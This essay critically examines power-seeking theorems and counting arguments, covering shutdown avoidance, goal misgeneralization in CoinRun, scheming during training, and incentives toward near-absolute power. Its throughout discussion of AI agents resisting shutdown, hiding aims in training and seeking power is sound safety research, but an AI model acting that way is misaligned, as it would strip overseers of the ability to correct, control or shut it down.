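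Turner (2022) drew a stronger conclusion in the abstract of his doctoral thesis, writing that since most agent goals conflict with ours, his theorems suggest an agent "would very probably resist correction". Moving from "most" goals to "very probably" requires assuming that all versions of the agent's goal are roughly equally likely. An observer who knows the goal has to reject that assumption.

### Counting goals and counting states

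One critic on an AI safety forum liked the paper's general approach but thought POWER was too sensitive to the choice of goal distribution, since a point credence can make any chosen state maximally powerful. Orbits are meant to avoid this problem, but the critic objected that they don't capture what people mean by "most". In ordinary usage, a claim is true of most goal distributions if a broad, uninformative prior over them gives it a probability above one half. A majority within each orbit is instead a series of local comparisons, and the critic thought this came close to assuming the conclusion.

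The ordinary meaning is hard to make precise because the space of all goal distributions has infinitely many dimensions and no equivalent of a uniform distribution. The critic tried two substitutes, and both gave the same answer as a single uniform distribution over goals.

The problem is easier for individual goals. In an environment with finitely many states, a goal is a finite list of numbers. Suppose the observer thinks that reshuffling a goal's rewards among the states never makes it more or less likely. If at least as many goals in every orbit give one state more POWER than another as give it less, the observer should think the first state at least as likely to have more POWER under the agent's goal as to have less. This is an ordinary probability, and it doesn't require rewards to be independent or uniform. Orbits are therefore a reasonable way to describe ignorance about a goal, and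 the critic's complaint is too strong in this case.

The symmetry is an assumption about the observer's credences, though. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight (the counting measure), and that people may be more likely to specify some members than others. In the earlier example, an observer with credence 1/2 in the shutdown goal has credence 1/7 in the two goals that favour R1, even though those two goals outnumber the shutdown goal two to one.

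Another of Thorstad's examples concerns how the modeller counts states. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. Inside, it can move from any state to any other in one step. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by the theorem, most goals favour going to Dreamland at least as much as going left or right.

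Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for defenders of the theorem. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could apparently remove the danger by telling their AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all the dream states as much the same, but then they give up counting states, which was the reason for expecting agents to avoid shutdown.

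The second answer seems right to me, and it makes a large difference in the fork example. Suppose Dreamland, which has 27 states, replaces shutdown in the fork. If each dream state's reward is a separate random draw, a farsighted agent enters Dreamland with probability 27/30, or 90%. If every goal rewards all 27 states equally, Dreamland counts as a single option however many states it has, and the agent enters it with probability 25%, the same as for shutdown.

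The prediction therefore depends on which differences between states might matter to the agent. An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goal has to guess which ones do. If the observer knows that the agent cares only about making paperclips, the dream states don't need to be counted, because they are all equally useless to the agent.

Shutdown avoidance may still be more than an artefact of labelling. Under many plausible goals, it matters what happens in the outside world but not what an idle computer is counting, which is a reason to expect agents with those goals to stay active. But this reason depends on a belief about what the agents' goals are, which we can't get from counting states.

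### Agents that can be given different goals

The theorems discussed so far assume that agents behave optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops this assumption. It considers any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses an outcome. A procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if some way of reshuffling the setting always turns a choice from the first set into a choice from the second.

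The paper's introductory example is a simplified *Pac-Man* in which the player dies to a ghost, gets a cherry or gets an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. Death has the highest utility in two of them and a piece of fruit does in the other four, so a player who maximises utility survives under most assignments.

The same reasoning covers even procedures that have no goal in any ordinary sense. One of the paper's examples takes a whole number from 1 to 6 and chooses death only if the number is 1, so it survives under five of its six settings. Another example always chooses death, whatever its setting. It isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

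The 2022 paper also shows that, under certain conditions, having more ways to reshuffle a goal guarantees a larger majority, which the earlier paper had left as an open question. If n different reshufflings each turn any setting that leads to shutdown into one that leads to survival, and their results never coincide, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as lead to shutdown. The fork has three such reshufflings, one for each outcome that can trade rewards with shutdown, so 18 settings lead to survival and 6 lead to shutdown.

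A larger n still does not change what an observer who knows the setting should predict. If the procedure with six settings has received the number 1, it will choose death, and it would do the same with a million settings.

Turner and Tadepalli give an example of this from *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. If the agent gets a reward of 1 for the initial state and nothing elsewhere, any reasonable training procedure will teach it to stay put. If the reward is moved to the state at the end of the game, a procedure that explores well enough would train the agent to go through the whole temple. The procedure is retargetable, but anyone who knows where the reward is, and knows that the agent has learned to pursue it, can predict whether the agent will stay put or go through the temple.

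Less capable procedures can't be redirected in this way. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can make it train an agent that does. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, because a useful training method can teach many different tasks. They conclude that sufficiently advanced training would produce agents that seek power in the real world for most settings of the reward function.

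This makes the permuted goals more concrete than they were in the original theorem, because they are now goals that developers could have given an agent by changing the reward. That partly answers Thorstad. If a company plans to train thousands of agents with rewards it hasn't yet chosen, facts about the other settings are relevant to the agents it will get.

How the company chooses those rewards still matters, because developers don't pick them by shuffling numbers among states. Turner and Tadepalli explicitly say that retargetability is a property of the training process, while power-seeking is a property of the trained agent. Once an agent exists and an observer knows its goal, the other settings describe agents that the developers didn't build.

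Another problem with applying the theorems to trained systems is that the reward used in training may not be the agent's goal. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge this in a footnote. They suggest that the theorem could still apply because different rewards would probably instil different internal goals, but they label this as speculation.

Turner later became much more critical of such arguments. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he attacks the argument that, because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, ordinary training will probably produce AI systems that secretly scheme against people. He includes his own two papers on power-seeking among the counting arguments he now considers irrelevant.

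In his main example, researchers trained a neural network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems involving two numbers of up to four digits, and it learned to add. An enormous number of functions give the right answer to all 992 problems, and almost all of them get most other problems wrong, so someone who counted functions would have expected the network to fail on new problems. It succeeded because training favours some functions heavily over others.

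This is good evidence against using a bare count to predict what training will produce, but it isn't evidence that trained systems will be safe, and Turner doesn't claim that it is. He still worries about people deliberately turning AI models into autonomous agents and giving them large projects. An observer may then know quite a lot about what the system is trying to do, and can check directly whether acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown would help. If the observer knows only how the system behaved in training, they can still rule out goals that don't fit that behaviour, but the remaining goals may not be symmetrical enough for the orbit theorems to apply.

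## When training fixes only part of the goal

A developer usually knows how an AI system behaved in training, and can rule out any goal for which that behaviour would have been a mistake. Krakovna and Kramár (2023) call the remaining goals the training-compatible goal set, and ask what these goals imply about a decision the system never faced in training. Under some simplifying assumptions, they prove that most goals in the set favour avoiding shutdown. An observer can therefore learn a great deal about an agent and still predict that it will avoid shutdown, as they would have if they knew nothing about it.

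The theorem is about standard reinforcement learning, not language models. It splits the states into those the agent visited in training and those it didn't. A goal is compatible with training if, in every visited state, the action the agent took has the highest expected reward under that goal. A compatible goal doesn't have to be the reward function the developers used, and two compatible goals can assign completely different rewards to the states the agent didn't visit.

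Later the agent enters a new state, where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. Krakovna and Kramár assume that none of the states it can reach from there, including shutdown, appeared in training.

Suppose the whole fork example lies outside an agent's training in this way. Training may have fixed the agent's rewards for thousands of other states, but shutdown, A, B and C could still have any rewards. If the observer still treats those four rewards as independent draws, staying on is best with probability 3/4, the same as before training.

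### Swapping the reward for shutdown

The proof uses Turner and Tadepalli's theorem about retargetable procedures, which involves counting the ways of reshuffling a goal that make the AI choose survival instead of shutdown. Krakovna and Kramár's contribution is to find reshufflings that keep the goal compatible with training.

Let u be the reward for the shutdown state, and let w be the reward for another unseen state that the agent can reach and keep returning to. In this model the agent receives u only once but w on every visit. Let V be the discounted number of visits to this second state, where a visit on the next step counts as 1 and later visits count for less. An agent that can go straight there and stay has V = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9.

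If shutting down is optimal for a compatible goal, its reward u must be at least wV, or the agent would do better by heading for the other state. When V is greater than 1, u is therefore greater than w, unless both are zero. After swapping the two rewards, shutting down brings w once, while the other state brings at least uV in total. Since uV is greater than w, shutting down is no longer optimal.

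For example, if V = 10 and a goal gives shutdown 0.9 and the other state 0.05, shutting down is worth 0.9 and staying on is worth 0.5. Swapping the two values makes shutting down worth 0.05 and staying on worth 9.

The agent visited neither state in training, so the swap doesn't change any reward it received. That is enough for the proof if compatibility depends only on those rewards. If compatibility depends on everything the agent could have done, the proof also requires that the training states don't lead into the new region. Otherwise, the swap could move a large reward to an unseen state that the agent should have left its training route to reach, and the new goal would no longer fit the agent's behaviour.

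Suppose there are n unseen states that the agent can revisit often enough for V to exceed 1. Each compatible goal that favours shutdown then has n swapped versions that don't. Two different goals never produce the same swapped version, because the state that received shutdown's old reward has the highest reward of the n, so the swap can be identified from the result. For every goal that favours shutdown, then, at least n others favour staying on, so at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown.

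The share is at least 1/2 for n = 1 and at least 9/10 for n = 9. The value of n depends on the discount rate γ as well as on the environment. If the agent first reaches a state on its second step and then stays, V exceeds 1 only when γ is above 1/2. If it arrives on the tenth step, γ must be above about 0.82. More patient agents therefore have more states to swap with.

These shares are minimums, and the true shares can be far higher. For example, if all the rewards are independent uniform draws and the agent can settle in any one of the n states, shutdown is best with probability 1/((n + 1)Vⁿ). With V = 10, this probability is 5% for n = 1 and one in ten billion for n = 9.

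These extreme numbers come from rewarding shutdown only once. In the fork, the reward for being shut down continues forever, like the rewards for A, B and C. That seems the better model when a goal depends on the agent being off, since the agent stays off. If the shutdown reward continues and the agent is farsighted, the share that avoids shutdown is exactly n/(n + 1) for independent uniform rewards, which is still a majority but no longer a near-certainty.

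Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, points out that results of this kind concern shutdown and keeping options open, and do not show that an agent will pursue power, let alone disempower humanity. An agent satisfies Krakovna and Kramár's conclusion even if it only declines to switch itself off and then stays in one harmless state.

### What happens as training covers more situations

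The theorem rests on five main assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal in training.
- Training is equally likely to produce any compatible goal.
- No state has a negative reward.
- The agent discounts the future only weakly.
- No training state is reachable from the new state.

The assumption about negative rewards matters because an AI that stays on can accumulate penalties as well as rewards. Suppose a goal assigns −0.5 to shutdown, counted once, and −0.1 per visit to the only alternative, which the AI would visit a discounted total of ten times. Staying on then yields −1 in total, so shutting down is better at −0.5.

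Broader training mainly makes the last assumption less likely to hold. A robot trained in one building might enter a new building with no way back to anything familiar. But the more places its training covers, the more likely a new situation is to lead back to one of them. The robot's past behaviour limits which rewards its goal can assign to familiar states, so swapping those rewards may produce a goal that no longer fits that behaviour. If the robot was shut down during training, every swap in the proof is in doubt, because they all involve shutdown.

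The theorem then gives no prediction, so it doesn't imply that the agent will accept shutdown. Suppose the observer learns from training that the agent's lasting reward for shutdown in the fork is s, while A, B and C remain unknown. Staying on is best unless all three are below s, so the probability that staying on is best is 1 − s³. This is 99% if s is 0.2 and 27% if s is 0.9. Before learning s, the observer should still put this probability at 3/4, the average over all the values s might have.

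Learning the reward of one of the other outcomes has a smaller effect. If the observer learns that A has reward a, staying on is best with probability (2 + a³)/3, which ranges from 2/3 to 1. A developer therefore learns more about this choice by testing an agent on shutdown than by testing it on one of the alternatives, but the result could strengthen the prediction that the agent will avoid shutdown.

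### Two goals in CoinRun

Krakovna and Kramár illustrate the compatible set with CoinRun, a simple video game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The level ends when the player either hits an obstacle and dies or collects the coin, which gives the only reward in the game.

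Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 generated game levels for 200 million steps. Every level had a coin, worth a reward of 10, at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents with the coin in random accessible places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

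Before the test, an observer could reasonably have narrowed the agent's goal to two candidates, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. Watching more training levels would not have shown which was right. By Bayes' rule, each observation multiplies the odds between two goals by how many times more probable the observed behaviour is under one than under the other. In training, both goals call for the same run to the right, so the multiplier is 1 and the odds are the same after 100,000 levels as after one.

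Moving the coin in the test levels gives an observer evidence about which goal the agent learned. Suppose, for illustration, that a coin-seeking agent would collect the coin in 95% of these levels, and an agent heading for the end would run into it by accident in 55%. An observer who starts at even odds should lower their credence in the coin goal to 10% after seeing the agent miss the coin once, but raise it only to 63% after seeing the agent collect it once.

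Agents do seem to get the coin by accident often. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels even though it didn't seek the coin out and kept moving right past it. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at staying alive. A success rate of almost 60% therefore doesn't show that getting coins was part of the agent's goal.

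The agent's attempt to survive is easier to predict than its destination. A dead player reaches neither the coin nor the end of the level, so an agent with either goal should avoid obstacles. An observer with credence p in the coin goal can predict the destination confidently only if p is close to 0 or 1, but can predict that the agent will try to survive whatever the value of p. This prediction doesn't require the two goals to be equally likely, whereas Krakovna and Kramár's theorem needs such an assumption because some goals in their set favour shutdown.

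The two goals agree only until the agent gets what it wants. An agent that wants the coin has a reason to resist being switched off before reaching it, but it willingly collects the coin even though doing so ends the level. Dodging obstacles in CoinRun is also not good evidence that agents protect themselves in unfamiliar situations, because these agents had plenty of direct practice. Training rewarded them only when they survived long enough to reach the coin.

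The two candidate goals also didn't cover every possibility, because "reaching the end" could mean reaching the wall or moving right. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going. Yet the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, gave its highest values to positions just before the wall. The critic and the part that chose actions had apparently learned different things, which weakens the assumption that the agent learned a single goal.

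### Whether all compatible goals are equally likely

Langosco and colleagues report that CoinRun agents behaved consistently when training was repeated from different random starting points. If training picked either goal with equal probability, about half of the agents should have gone for the coin. The researchers also trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out cases where the red line blocked its way. Both colour and shape fitted the training, but the learning process was biased towards colour.

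Drawing uniformly from every goal compatible with training gives even worse predictions. Outside training, such a goal can reward anything, including reaching one arbitrary square of a maze. If a maze has 400 squares and the learned goal rewards reaching one of them at random, the agent has only a 1 in 400 chance of heading for the corner where its reward used to be. But Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even after the cheese had moved.

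Critics of the theorem have used this kind of evidence to argue that real agents' goals aren't drawn uniformly at random, and they are right. But their examples test whether the compatible set predicts where an agent will go, and Krakovna and Kramár claim only that the agent will tend to avoid shutdown.

That narrower claim can still hold if training is somewhat biased towards goals that favour shutdown. Suppose training is at most k times as likely to produce such a goal as to produce any one of its n swapped versions. The chance that the agent accepts shutdown is then at most k/(k + n). With n = 9 and no bias (k = 1), this limit is 10%. A ninefold bias (k = 9) raises it to 50%, at which point the theorem no longer supports a prediction.

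Biases in learning could easily be larger than that. In one common model, each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its probability. Bengio and colleagues use this model in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) to argue that a Bayesian system would disfavour theories with hidden agendas, since ten extra bits of instructions make a theory 1,024 times less likely. If accepting shutdown took ten fewer bits to describe than each of the nine alternatives, the limit would be 99%, which would be useless. If it took ten more bits, the limit would be about 0.01%. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth for a real network, and counting the alternatives doesn't help us find out.

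The broader dispute is about the counting argument for scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well in training so it can pursue other aims later. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reject that argument on the same grounds as Turner, using the same example of a network that learned to add.

One possible defence of counting is that networks can't represent functions that fit the training examples and fail on new ones. Belrose and Pope answer with an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, which found that networks can represent such functions but ordinary training avoids them. The researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks had nearly perfect training accuracy but less than 53% test accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% test accuracy,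 even though many of the bad solutions lay close by.

This is strong evidence against a uniform draw over functions, but it is much too weak to support Belrose and Pope's conclusion that spontaneous scheming deserves a credence of perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting one argument for scheming only removes a reason to expect it. A credence that low also needs positive evidence that training favours something else.

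The main reply is that they count the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argues for counting settings of the network's parameters, because simple functions correspond to many more settings than complicated ones do. Counting this way predicts that networks will generalise. Experiments provide some support for his premise. Mingard and colleagues (2025), discussed in *Solomonoff induction* (2026), sampled a network's parameters at random and found a bias towards simple functions that hardly depended on how they sampled. However, they studied functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs, which are very different from an agent's goals.

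Steven Byrnes, another researcher who replied to the essay, says counting goals and favoring simple ones amount to much the same thing, because a simpler specification leaves more bits free to take any value. A reviewer of the essay asked a different commenter, who wanted to weight goals by their complexity, what counting still adds if simplicity supplies the weights. The reviewer also pointed to CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents became much better at pursuing it elsewhere. The agents learned something close to the intended goal, even though an enormous number of strange goals would also have fitted those levels, such as seeking the coin only in the exact layouts used in training.

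Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found something similar in *Goal Misgeneralization*, where agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level later collected coins placed anywhere. But varied training doesn't always remove the wrong goal so quickly. In Langosco and colleagues' maze, agents kept using the top right corner as a guide even when the cheese could appear some distance from it in training. They stopped only when the region where the cheese could appear was quite large. An observer who ruled out the corner as a goal because it no longer matched the training reward perfectly would have been wrong about these agents.

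Byrnes also argues that an agent capable enough to understand that it is in training could behave well there for the sake of almost any long-term goal, because good behaviour would keep it in a position to pursue that goal later. Its behaviour in training would then rule out very few goals. Byrnes says such scheming is far beyond the CoinRun agents, so their success with a few random coins is weak evidence about agents that could scheme.

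A May 2026 post, *Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, continued the dispute by comparing a random goal to a random chord of a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inside the circle is 1/3, 1/2 or 1/4, depending on whether one picks the chord's endpoints, its distance from the centre along a radius, or its midpoint at random. Which answer is correct depends on how the chord was made. One commenter replied that goals friendly to humans would be rare under almost any reasonable way of sampling. The author accepted that counting gives some evidence, but thought it should get less weight the further the sampling is from how developers actually train systems.

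By that standard, drawing a separate reward for each state uniformly at random is a poor model. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts Tom Mitchell's 1980 argument that examples alone never determine how to generalise, so a learner needs some other basis for choosing. If every unseen state gets an independent reward, the agent's goal in familiar states has no influence on its goal in new ones. The theorem therefore assumes an agent that can find the best course in a new situation but whose goal hasn't generalised at all. Real networks seem to generalise both their skills and their preferences from training, sometimes in ways nobody wanted.

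A more realistic prediction about shutdown would start from what training taught the agent about similar events. That prediction can be hard to make even in a simple game like CoinRun, where levels end both when the player dies and when the player collects the coin. An agent that generalised from those endings might treat being switched off as a failure or as a success.

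## Options that serve every goal, and agents near absolute power

Learning an agent's goal can reverse a prediction about shutdown if each option leads to some outcome that the other doesn't. If one option allows every outcome the other does and more, learning the goal can't reverse the prediction, because an agent that chooses the broader option can still reach any outcome the narrower one allows.

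In the fork example, neither action has this advantage, since an agent that stays on can never shut down later. But if the hub had an off switch, staying on would lead to a choice among A, B, C and shutdown, while shutting down immediately would lead only to shutdown. For a farsighted agent, staying on would then be at least as good as shutting down under every goal and better under some, which decision theorists call weak dominance.

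Even when staying on serves every goal, knowing the goal can make that fact useless for prediction. An agent that wants only to shut down doesn't care whether it shuts down now or from the hub. If it settles ties by tossing a coin, an observer who knows nothing about the goal should put the chance of staying on at 7/8, which is 3/4 for the goals that favour A, B or C, plus half of the remaining 1/4. As the observer becomes certain of the shutdown goal, the chance falls to 1/2, whereas in the original fork it falls to 0.

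### Power as a larger set of lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) builds a general theory from comparisons like this one. Turner and colleagues assume that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, and Tarsney wanted a version of instrumental convergence without that assumption.

Tarsney's agent follows a path through a finite decision tree. At some points the agent chooses a branch, and at others the branch is random, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in one of at least three final outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, which determines the probability of each outcome. Tarsney calls such a set of probabilities a lottery. Each position offers the agent the set of lotteries it can get from there, including by randomising.

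A goal in this setting is a utility function, which gives each final outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the agent maximises expected utility. To represent ignorance, Tarsney draws the utility function at random under three conditions:

- Swapping utilities between outcomes never makes a goal more or less likely.
- Every region of possible goals has some probability.
- Goals that value all outcomes equally have probability zero, since a system with such a goal would have nothing to pursue.

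He doesn't assume that utilities are uniform or independent.

Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of instrumental convergence for an agent choosing between two positions. A ranking of positions is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower-ranked one, strictly convergent if it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked one, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every distribution that meets his conditions.

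On his account, an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries. He gives four precise definitions of "wider". The last column of this table applies them to an observer who knows the goal, a case he doesn't discuss.

| Power relation | What the stronger position offers | Convergence when the goal is unknown | When the goal is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the weaker one offers, and more | Strict | Can become a tie but never reverses |
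| Interiority | Every lottery the weaker one offers, with room to vary each in every direction | Absolute | Holds unless the agent values all outcomes equally |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling outcomes | Weak | Can reverse |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling outcomes | Strict | Can reverse |

Interiority gives the strongest prediction. For example, the weaker position might leave the outcome to a fair die, while the stronger one lets the agent choose any lottery over the same outcomes. Whatever the agent wants, it can improve on the die by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. An observer who learns the goal finds out only which way the agent will move the probability.

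Relabelling makes many more positions comparable, but it loses this guarantee. For example, one position might give a 60% chance of A, while another gives a chance of C that the agent can adjust slightly around 60%. The second position has more power by permuted interiority, and a random agent is more likely to choose it, but an agent known to want A will choose the first. The original fork also depends on relabelling, since shutdown isn't among the outcomes available from the hub.

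Tarsney argues that survival usually beats death because a surviving agent's options include the only one left to a destroyed agent. A destroyed agent gets the lottery over whatever happens without it, and a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing. He grants that this idealises a little. An idle machine and a dead one may well be equivalent for a goal of making paperclips, but they differ under a goal that rewards being switched off. Under that goal, the surviving agent's options include the destroyed agent's only if it can also switch itself off later.

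He makes a similar case for free information, which an agent can always ignore. The argument assumes that nobody else reacts to what the agent knows. Gallow describes an agent that wants only paperclips and faces a perfect predictor. The predictor has already given the agent 100 paperclips if it predicted that the agent would later hand over 1, and nothing otherwise. The agent will learn the prediction unless it gives up 90 paperclips.

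Gallow's agent treats its choices as evidence of what the predictor did, and it can't commit to a choice in advance. If it knows the prediction, it has no reason to hand over the 1, so the predictor will have given it nothing. If it pays to stay ignorant, it will hand over the 1 and finish with 9. Tarsney's trees exclude such cases because the trees' chance events have fixed probabilities. If people try to predict what an AI will do with new abilities, having more abilities could put the AI at a disadvantage.

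### Two options that power cannot rank

Most real options involve trade-offs, so neither set of lotteries contains the other. Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover every pair of positions and still be even weakly convergent. His proof uses a pair of options that is easy to follow with three outcomes:

- **Veto:** the agent rules out one outcome, and the other two each have probability 1/2.
- **Boost:** the agent raises one outcome's probability to 3/5, and the other two each have probability 1/5.

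If an agent values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0, the veto is worth 1 and the boost is worth 4/5. If it values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0, the veto is worth 1/2 and the boost is worth 3/5. Tarsney calls the first agent easy to please and the second hard to please. The first mostly wants protection from the worst outcome, while the second wants a better chance of the best.

Let m be the value of the agent's second choice on a scale where its worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1. The veto is worth (1 + m)/2 and the boost is worth (3 + m)/5, so the agent takes the veto when m is above 1/3. An observer who knows m can therefore predict the choice without knowing which outcome the agent wants most.

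If an ignorant observer assumes that utilities are drawn independently and uniformly, every value of m is equally likely, and the agent takes the veto with probability 2/3. Squaring every utility lowers this to about 53%, and cubing it lowers this to about 43%, so the agent becomes more likely to decline the veto than to take it. Neither change affects the order in which any agent ranks the outcomes, and both satisfy Tarsney's conditions for ignorance. In the fork, squaring the rewards left the chance of staying on at 3/4, because that choice depended only on which outcome was best.

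Tarsney also considers a complete measure of power, which takes the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes and averages it over all sets. The average is 0.6875 for the veto and 0.65 for the boost, so the veto confers more power by this measure. The measure is reasonable, but it doesn't help predict what a hard-to-please agent will do.

### Near-absolute power

Trade-offs matter less when one of the options is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery that another position offers, so no other position is better, whatever the agent's goal. Tarsney doubts that any agent could have absolute power, but he points out that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

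Suppose an agent's utility runs from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. If it can bring about any outcome with a probability of at least 0.99, its expected utility is at least 0.99, whatever its goal is. Every agent prefers this near-absolute power to the boost, which is worth at most 0.8 to any agent. The veto can be as good as near-absolute power only if the agent values its middle outcome at 0.98 or more.

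Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. He makes an exception for agents whose prospects are already very good without such power, and for cases where seeking it has large downsides. If future AI systems instead operate in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people can't control everything, he thinks convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting their behavior.

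An agent can have absolute power in this sense without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, and Tarsney leaves open when an agent would benefit from disempowering others. The argument shows that agents would like to be able to get any outcome, but an agent whose wishes people already grant doesn't need to overpower them.

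### Gallow's randomly sampled desires

Gallow finds less convergence, partly because he describes outcomes in more detail. He thinks real decisions are what he calls grand-world decisions, in which the outcome includes what the agent did. Two different acts therefore can't lead to the same outcome, whereas in a small-world decision they can. An agent that loves calculating digits of pi might hate to stop to repurpose humanity's atoms, and a model shouldn't rule out that preference in advance.

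Set inclusion then no longer holds, because no two acts share an outcome. In the fork with the off switch, shutting down at once and shutting down from the hub become different outcomes, which a goal can value differently. This changes little for an observer who knows nothing about the goal. Four of the five outcomes lie beyond the hub, so the chance of staying on is 4/5 instead of 7/8. But if the observer learns that the agent wants to shut down at once, the chance falls to 0 instead of 1/2.

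Gallow samples the agent's desires by giving each possible world a random value. The values are independent of one another, have the same expected value, and are equally likely to fall above or below it. He then proves that, in any one-off decision, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two acts.

So when there are several acts, none can have more than a 1/2 chance of being best. Gallow also shows that with n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four.

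Between these limits, he finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, assuming that values follow a normal distribution. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average of many independent values, so it is usually near the middle. An act with a certain result is more often very good or very bad, and the very good ones get chosen. The effect is modest. In one of his examples, the three acts have chances of being chosen of about 38%, 33% and 29%. An act with one certain result has about a 40% chance against two acts that each spread their probability evenly over four worlds.

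He finds two more biases in decisions with several stages. One is that the agent tends to preserve its desires, because keeping them lets it choose the world it now prefers, while changing them leaves the choice to a future self that may want something else. In his simplest example, keeping its desires leaves two worlds open and changing them leaves one, so the agent keeps them with probability 2/3 if the values it assigns to the three worlds come from the same distribution. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* objects to goal preservation on the grounds that an agent that has changed its goal isn't thereby failing to pursue a goal it still has.

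The agent also favours choices that leave it more options later. If it sees one prize a day for five days and can keep only one, it passes up the first with probability 4/5, for the same reason that an agent in the fork tends to stay on. With 100 prizes, the probability rises to 99%.

Gallow nevertheless denies that a preference for more choices is a preference for survival. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it gets the same choice again, for up to five rounds. The agent has six possible plans, and only one of them takes the safe option at the start. An agent equally likely to adopt any of the plans would therefore start with roulette five times out of six.

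Gallow is even less convinced that these biases lead to power over people. Other agents tend to force decisions on us, so a future without humans might contain fewer choices. A plan to eliminate humanity would depend on how people responded, so it might leave a great deal to chance. An act can also be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. Someone who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably pick neither. When a reader suggested that most random goals would favour gaining control early and using it later, Gallow replied that he wasn't at all confident about what would happen.

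These are good reasons not to infer "fewer humans" from "more choices". The assumption that values are independent is harder to accept, although Gallow grants random desires only for the sake of argument. For example, an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips assigns the same value to all worlds with equally many paperclips.

For that agent, different acts can share an outcome, so set inclusion applies again. To use a dominance argument, the observer has to know which differences the agent ignores, but not which outcomes it prefers. Learning the goal can reveal those differences, which makes the prediction of power-seeking firmer than it was when the goal was unknown.

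### Costs, failure and goals satisfied with little

Even an agent that would gladly accept absolute power might not try to get it. Let q be the chance that an attempt succeeds, and v the value of the best thing the agent can have without trying. Let c be the cost to the agent of the attempt itself, including any dislike of what it would have to do. If failure brings its worst outcome, with a value of 0, the attempt is worthwhile when

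q > v + c

An agent with v = 0.1 and no costs would try if it had an 11% chance of success, but one with v = 0.95 wouldn't try even with a 90% chance.

Tarsney leaves open how likely a random agent is to seek power when it might fail. A simple model shows how much the answer depends on the kind of goal. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes. The agent can accept one particular outcome, or try for absolute power and get its worst outcome if it fails. The attempt has no other downside.

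| Chance of success | Independent uniform utilities | All but one outcome worth 1, the other worth 0 | One outcome worth 1, all others worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1% | 99% |
| 50% | 50% | 1% | 99% |
| 90% | 89% | 1% | 99% |

The entries give the chance that the agent makes the attempt. With uniform utilities, this is close to the attempt's chance of success. An easily pleased agent tries only if the outcome on offer is the one it can't stand, and a hard-to-please agent tries unless the outcome is the one it wants. None of these goal distributions favours any outcome over another. Tarsney doesn't allow the last two, because they rule out most goals, but he does allow distributions arbitrarily close to them. Not knowing which outcomes the agent prefers is therefore compatible with almost any prediction, even when the prize is absolute power.

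This gives developers a reason to care about goals that take little to satisfy. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying an AI's unintended preferences when doing so takes few resources, as long as nobody has caught the AI behaving dangerously. It argues that refusing needlessly turns a cooperative situation into an adversarial one. In the formula, satisfying the AI raises v. If v rises from 0.2 to 0.97, an attempt with a 60% chance of success is no longer worthwhile.

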